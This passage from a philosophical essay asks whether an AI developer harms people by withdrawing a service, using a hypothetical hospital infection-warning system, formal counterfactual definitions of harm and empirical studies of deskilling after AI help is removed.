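An AI system's aims may be its own even though its developer trained them into it. Instructors trained the lifeguard, and we still credit her with the rescue. It matters more that the developer can keep changing those aims. Anthropic restricts Fable 5 partly by training it to decline dangerous requests and partly by using classifiers to block them. If Fable 5 were a rescuer, the classifiers would stop it from helping, whereas the training would leave no willing rescuer to stop. The woman with the blood test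 would get no answer either way, and it is hard to believe that only one of these methods gives her a complaint against Anthropic.

Fable 5 also helps people whom no rescuer should help. Anthropic built its filters because a person making a weapon can disguise a request as ordinary research. That Fable 5 can be deceived this way is a reason to doubt that it is an agent, as a human rescuer is, but not a conclusive one, since criminals also deceive nurses and bank clerks. Even if Fable 5 were an agent, this risk would give Anthropic a good reason to restrain it, just as a fire chief may order a firefighter to stay out of a building that is about to fall on the people below.

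A system like Fable 5 therefore seems more like a tool than a rescuer. It mostly acts on request and depends on other people's machines, and the company can rewrite whatever aims it has. This may become less true as systems work for longer on unsupervised tasks, but there is unlikely to be a clear point at which a product becomes a rescuer.

Developers can't adopt this description only when it suits them. If Fable 5's help to a patient is really Anthropic's help, so is its help to a criminal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who has put poison in a teapot and can either warn the man about to drink from it or save five strangers from drowning. It seems she must warn the man, because otherwise she will have killed him. A developer whose model is helping attackers break into hospitals is far less guilty than a poisoner, since it meant no harm and the attackers made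 their own choices. But it has more reason than a bystander to stop the attacks, and that reason may sometimes outweigh the help its other users would lose.

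## Whether withdrawal leaves people worse off than if they had never been helped

A developer's claim that it only took back its own help is weakest when people end up worse off than if they had never had the help. This could happen at St Anne's if the nurses have stopped looking for infections themselves. Experiments can help show how often this happens, but the answer also depends on what one compares the patients' situation with.

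### Choosing a baseline

Saying that an event harmed someone usually means that it left her worse off than she would have been in some other situation, called the baseline. Under the most widely accepted version of this idea, the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off.

One difficulty is that many failures to help then count as harms. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) discuss an example in which Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so Batman's decision counts as harming him, which sounds wrong. By the same reasoning, a developer that never enables the hospital's warning harms every patient the warning would have saved.

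Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, make the baseline explicit by comparing what an agent did with a default action. For a patient at the hospital, they would calculate the harm as follows:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

Here a is what the developer did, such as switching the warning off, and ā is the default action, such as leaving it on. The letter x stands for circumstances that the developer's choice doesn't affect, such as how ill the patient was when she arrived. Her actual outcome is y, and y′ is an outcome she might have had under the default. Y(ā) is her outcome under the default, and P is the probability that it would have been y′, given the facts of her actual case. Estimating P requires a causal model of the hospital. U measures how good an outcome is for the patient, and Σ means adding up the results for every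 possible y′. The "max" term counts an alternative only if she would have been better off in it.

If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the harm to a patient who died is the probability that she would have lived under the default action.

Richens and colleagues define benefit in the same way, but count only the alternatives in which the patient would have been worse off. They prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. Their main example shows why benefit and harm should still be measured separately. A disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments leave 80% of patients alive, but the first harms nobody, whereas one in ten patients given the second dies when they would have recovered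 without it.

Beckers and colleagues object to measuring harm against a default action. If a doctor prescribes the standard medicine and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction, the doctor has accidentally harmed her. But if that prescription is the default action, the formula gives a harm of zero. Similarly, a developer might adopt a policy of retiring every model after a year, then claim that retirement is the default and so could never harm anyone.

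They propose a default level of well-being, d, instead. On their definition, an action harms someone if its outcome, o, is worse for her than the default, and if the action caused o rather than some better outcome that a different action would have brought about. The first condition is written u(o) < d, where u measures how good an outcome is for her. Robin has no reason to expect golf clubs, so d is his well-being without them, and Batman doesn't harm him by keeping them. But if Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and received new clubs at the start of every season, d plausibly includes the clubs, and Batman does harm him by keeping them.

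Beckers and colleagues also define strict harm, which requires that the alternative action would not have led to something even worse. In their example, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence and injures its passenger, who would have been injured much more severely if the car had hit a stationary vehicle instead. The car harms him but doesn't strictly harm him, so its manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. A developer could make a similar argument if its warning system was about to fail in a way that would have killed more patients than switching it off did.

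They regard it as an advantage that people can disagree about d, since this shows what a dispute about harm is about. But it also means the definition can't settle the dispute between the hospital and the developer. The hospital will say its patients' default is the protection they had last year, and the developer will say it is the protection they would have had if the system had never existed.

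### The hospital in numbers

Suppose 50 patients a year would die of infections at St Anne's if the warning system had never existed. While it runs, 40 die. After the developer switches it off, 54 die, because the nurses have lost practice at spotting infections themselves.

| The warning system | Deaths a year | Compared with continued service | Compared with never having had it |
|---|---|---|---|
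| Never existed | 50 | 10 more | – |
| Is running | 40 | – | 10 fewer |
| Has been switched off | 54 | 14 more | 4 more |

A developer that withholds the warning gives up the chance to save ten lives a year. If it instead provides the warning and later withdraws it, 14 more patients die than if it had kept the warning on. Ten of them would also have died if the hospital had never had the warning. The other four deaths are the reliance loss, the amount by which people are worse off after aid ends than if they had never received it.

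The definition that Beckers and colleagues propose gives different results for the two versions of the hospital case if the default, d, is the level of safety at which 50 patients die. A developer that never supplies the warning does no harm, because 50 deaths is no worse than the default, but one that switches it off does, because 54 deaths is worse than the default and leaving the warning on would have led to only 40. If the nurses had kept all their skills, deaths would have gone back to 50, and the shutdown would have harmed nobody on this definition, even though ten more patients would have died than the year before. But if the developer had promised to keep the service running, d might be the level at which 40 patients die, and the shutdown would then do harm even if deaths only returned to 50.

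The developer can't use the smaller figure when it decides whether to shut the system down. By then it has already supplied the warning and can only leave it on or switch it off, so 14 lives a year depend on its decision for as long as the nurses remain out of practice. The figure of four comes from comparing supplying the warning and later withdrawing it with never supplying it at all. That comparison is a good way to judge how the developer has treated the hospital over the years, but telling the board that the shutdown will cause only four deaths would be a serious mistake.

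People who never received any aid, such as a patient admitted a month after the shutdown, can also complain of reliance loss. If she dies of an infection that, before the hospital had the system, a nurse would have noticed, she is worse off because the developer supplied the system and then withdrew it. She doesn't have to show that she had a share in the hospital's protection. In practice, though, nobody could tell which of the 54 patients would have lived.

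All these figures are net, and a small net figure can hide larger losses to individuals. Perhaps the year with the system taught the hospital to take blood samples earlier, and this now saves five patients a year who would have died if the system had never existed. Since deaths have still risen from 50 to 54, another nine patients must be dying who would have lived. The reliance loss is four lives because the five patients saved are subtracted from the nine lost, but those five would be little consolation to the families of the nine.

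The length of the loss also matters. If the system ran for one year and the nurses take a year to recover, ten patients are saved and four extra patients die, a net gain of six lives. If the nurses take three years to recover and four extra patients die each year, the total is 12 deaths, and the hospital would have done better never to have had the system. Even in the first case, the patients who die after the withdrawal are not the ones the system saved.

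Richens and colleagues let a decision-maker give extra weight to harm by subtracting λ times the harm from the utility, where λ (lambda) measures how averse they are to harming people. Suppose the developer knows in advance that it can run the warning for only one year. It expects to save ten lives that year without causing any deaths, and then expects the nine deaths and five rescues in the year after. That would save a net six lives compared with never supplying the warning, so the developer should go ahead if λ is zero. But if λ is more than two-thirds, the penalty for the nine deaths outweighs the six lives, and the developer should never start. Many people would find this too cautious, because ten patients whom the warning would have saved would die in the first year.

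### What causes the reliance loss

The four extra deaths have at least two causes. If the developer had never supplied the warning, 50 patients would have died, and if it had left the warning on, 40 would have. Only supplying the warning and then withdrawing it leads to 54 deaths. Blaming just one of these steps would be arbitrary.

This resembles McMahan's case in which someone infects a person and later disconnects the machine keeping him alive. Disconnecting it turns the earlier infection into a killing. If the developer's software weakened the nurses' skills, one could similarly say that shutting it down lets patients die and makes having supplied it a cause of harm. But the infection did the person no good, whereas the software's warning saved ten lives a year and the hospital had asked for it.

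A back brace may be a closer comparison. A physiotherapist gives a patient a brace that supports her so well that her muscles weaken, and when he takes it back, she is in more pain than before she had it. Much of that loss is her own doing if he told her to exercise and she didn't, but he is much more responsible if he told her the brace made exercise unnecessary. The developer's responsibility likewise depends on whether it told the hospital to keep up its own checks or sold the system as a replacement for them. But the patients at St Anne's bear the loss, and they had no say in whether the nurses kept in practice.

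Notice and retraining could reduce the loss. Suppose the developer warns the hospital three months ahead, and the nurses spend that time practising their old checks with the system still running as a safeguard. In the year after the shutdown, 51 patients die instead of 54. The reliance loss falls from four lives to one, but 11 more patients still die than would have with continued service. Retraining can't easily prevent the other ten deaths, because the nurses were missing those infections before the system arrived.

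If the developer could easily have arranged this and didn't, it is more natural to attribute three of the deaths to how it withdrew the warning than to its decision to do so. The developer might have had an excellent reason for the shutdown and still have carried it out carelessly.

### Evidence from colonoscopy

The nearest real cases to the nurses' involve doctors who use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months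 after.

The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before they had the software. Afterwards, the figure was 22.4% of 648 examinations, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned to work without the software.

The study is observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they may have differed in other ways. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, cautioned against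 concluding that AI alone was responsible.

The results with the software switched on are puzzling too, because doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, more than without it in the same months but no more than before it arrived. Perhaps the software weakened the doctors' own performance by at least as much as it added. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI because the doctors working without it had already got worse from using it. But something else may have lowered detection in the later months, with or without AI. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination without AI barely changed, so it is unclear how much the patients lost.

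These doctors still had the software and used it on other days. If the software did weaken their skills, the result suggests that switching the warning off every few days may not keep the nurses at St Anne's in practice.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested something closer to a shutdown. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then after the researchers had removed it. The researchers recorded how often a doctor found at least one polyp, a small growth, measuring 5 mm or more:

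| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the periods before and after AI. They suggest that doctors may lose some skill while using AI and regain it once the AI is gone. If so, the nurses at St Anne's might need only weeks to recover their skills.

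This trial wasn't randomised either, and every doctor went through the three periods in the same order. For the less experienced doctors, an average of about 17 months passed between the first and last periods, so ordinary learning may have hidden a loss. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. The experienced doctors had gained nothing measurable from the software, and people are less likely to become dependent on a tool that doesn't help them. The trial is therefore weak evidence about a system like the one at St Anne's, which cuts deaths by a fifth.

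A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline either. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, reports that doctors who used the software kept getting better at finding adenomas without it. But it also reports that they found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group examined without the software. One possible reason is that the software draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. If so, withdrawing it might leave patients better off.

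There is still very little direct evidence that clinicians lose skills after exposure to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only the Polish study in its search for such evidence.

### Experiments in which people lost AI help

Randomised experiments give stronger evidence that people can end up worse off than if they had never had help, because chance decides who gets it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested AI tutors on nearly a thousand students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025). According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the students came from about fifty classrooms at one large Turkish high school, and the experiment ran over four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023.

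One group of students practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails generative AI can harm education* explains that another group used GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A third had only textbooks and notes. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that while students had the tutors, those with GPT Base did 48% better than the third group, and those with GPT Tutor did 127% better. It also reports that when the researchers took the tutors away, the GPT Base students did 17% worse than those who had never had one, a loss that GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented.

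The GPT Base students had used the model as what the researchers called a "crutch" and had not learned to do the problems alone. The experiment is therefore more relevant to a nurse who trains at St Anne's after the warning system arrives, and never learns to recognise an infection without it, than to the experienced nurses who already had that skill and let it fade. It also shows that a provider can affect the size of the reliance loss long before it withdraws anything. If the hospital's system asked nurses what they had noticed before telling them what it had found, they might cope much better when it stopped.

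The loss can begin quickly. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three online experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. On average, people who had lost the assistant solved 57% of these, while people who had never had it solved 74%. Those who had lost it also skipped nearly twice as many.

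That gap was probably too large because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed many weak participants from the group working alone but few from the group that could copy answers. They corrected this in a second experiment by testing everyone beforehand without AI. Among the 585 people they kept, those who lost the assistant solved 71% of the final problems and the others solved 77%. The difference was statistically significant but small, and the groups no longer differed significantly in how often they skipped a problem.

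In the second experiment, the loss was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the assistant. People chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison isn't randomised. But it fits the result of the Turkish study, in which researchers randomly assigned students to a tutor that gave hints.

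The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and participants earned the same whether or not their answers were right, so they had much less reason to persist than a nurse with a sick patient. Liu and colleagues took the assistant away without warning and tested people immediately afterward. The experiments therefore don't show whether the effect would have lasted until the next morning, or how much of the loss advance notice would have prevented.

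### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns, and the service returned later that month. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used public activity on the code-sharing site GitHub to compare over 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. They reported that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered, although people still sometimes cite the ban as evidence that losing AI does great harm.

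The 50% figure refers only to the likelihood that a programmer with a listed employer or other organisation would release a new version of some software. Such releases were rare on any given day, and broader measures of these programmers' activity didn't change significantly.

The same economists replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used data on more than 36,000 programmers and found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of their output. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, while experienced ones resolved slightly fewer reported problems in their code. One possible explanation is that ChatGPT in 2023 made many errors that beginners didn't notice.

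The study is observational, and the ban was easy to get round. Many Italians seem to have used tools that disguised their location, and GitHub's own AI coding assistant still worked. The more basic problem is the baseline, because Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italians who lost ChatGPT with programmers elsewhere who kept it. In the hospital example, that comparison would measure the 14 lives, not the four. Even if Italian output had halved for a month, this wouldn't show that the programmers were worse off than if ChatGPT had never existed.

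The #Keep4o users who protested GPT-4o's removal described real losses, but neither study of their posts compared them with people who had never used the model.

### What the four views must concede

The randomised experiments show that withdrawal can leave people who are learning something or answering questions online worse off, at least briefly, than if they had never been helped. The Polish and Norwegian results for experienced professionals conflict, and none of these studies measured deaths. The studies of students, programmers and Polish doctors used systems from 2023 or earlier. People may rely more on better systems and lose more when those systems stop, so each of the four views about withdrawal needs to allow for large losses as well as small ones.

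The view that a developer who ends its own aid merely lets harm happen is weakest when the nurses have lost a lot of skill. Kamm's defence of withdrawal applies to patients who lose only what the developer's help gave them, which is true of ten of the 14 at St Anne's but not of the other four. A defender of the view could say that the shutdown still only allows those four deaths, and that the developer did harm, if any, by supplying the system in a way that weakened the nurses' skills. But this doesn't help the developer much, because it is responsible for supplying the system too. If the loss of skill is small or lasts only a few weeks, the developer's original defence covers nearly everything that happened.

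Woollard's emphasis on ownership also fails to account for these four deaths when the system is hosted. The developer took away nothing the hospital owned, yet the hospital is worse off than if it had never dealt with the developer. The nurses' skills faded because they stopped using them, and on Woollard's account an absence of this kind is normally just a background condition. This makes it hard to argue that the developer damaged something that belonged to the nurses. So if reliance losses are large, she would have to accept that ownership explains only part of what can make withdrawal worse than withholding. If the losses are small, her view of the copy in the hospital's basement would not change, since disabling that copy does harm even if the nurses are as alert as ever.

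Defenders of the equivalence thesis can say that a reliance loss is just another way for other things to be unequal. Their test already allows for it by comparing St Anne's with the hospital whose supplier went bankrupt, where 14 lives a year also depend on the developer. The thesis survives, but it would give little reason to treat an ordinary new customer and an existing one alike, because a developer that turns away a hospital that has never had the warning fails to save ten lives a year rather than 14.

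Large losses would also weaken the argument that developers should freely try an ability because they can always withdraw it. A ninety-day trial on a few wards isn't fully reversible if the nurses' skills decline in the first month, so the developer would have to consider that risk before starting. If losses are small or brief, trials are safer, and some of the reluctance to withdraw aid may be the bias that Wilkinson and colleagues describe.

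Large reliance losses make withdrawal worse than withholding even when nobody has broken a promise or reopened a fair decision. Suppose the developer had told St Anne's every month that the warning might stop, and had promised nothing. The hospital would have had no right to expect the service to continue, but four more patients would still have died than if it had never had the system. Defenders of the view that expectations and earlier allocations make withdrawal harder to justify would predict that withdrawal is worse here, but for a different reason, so they would have to treat such losses as a separate reason against it.

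If the losses are small, promises and fair allocations are the only support left for the view. They may be enough in some cases. A developer that promised St Anne's two years of service and stopped after one has broken its word, even if the nurses are as good at finding infections as they were before the system arrived.
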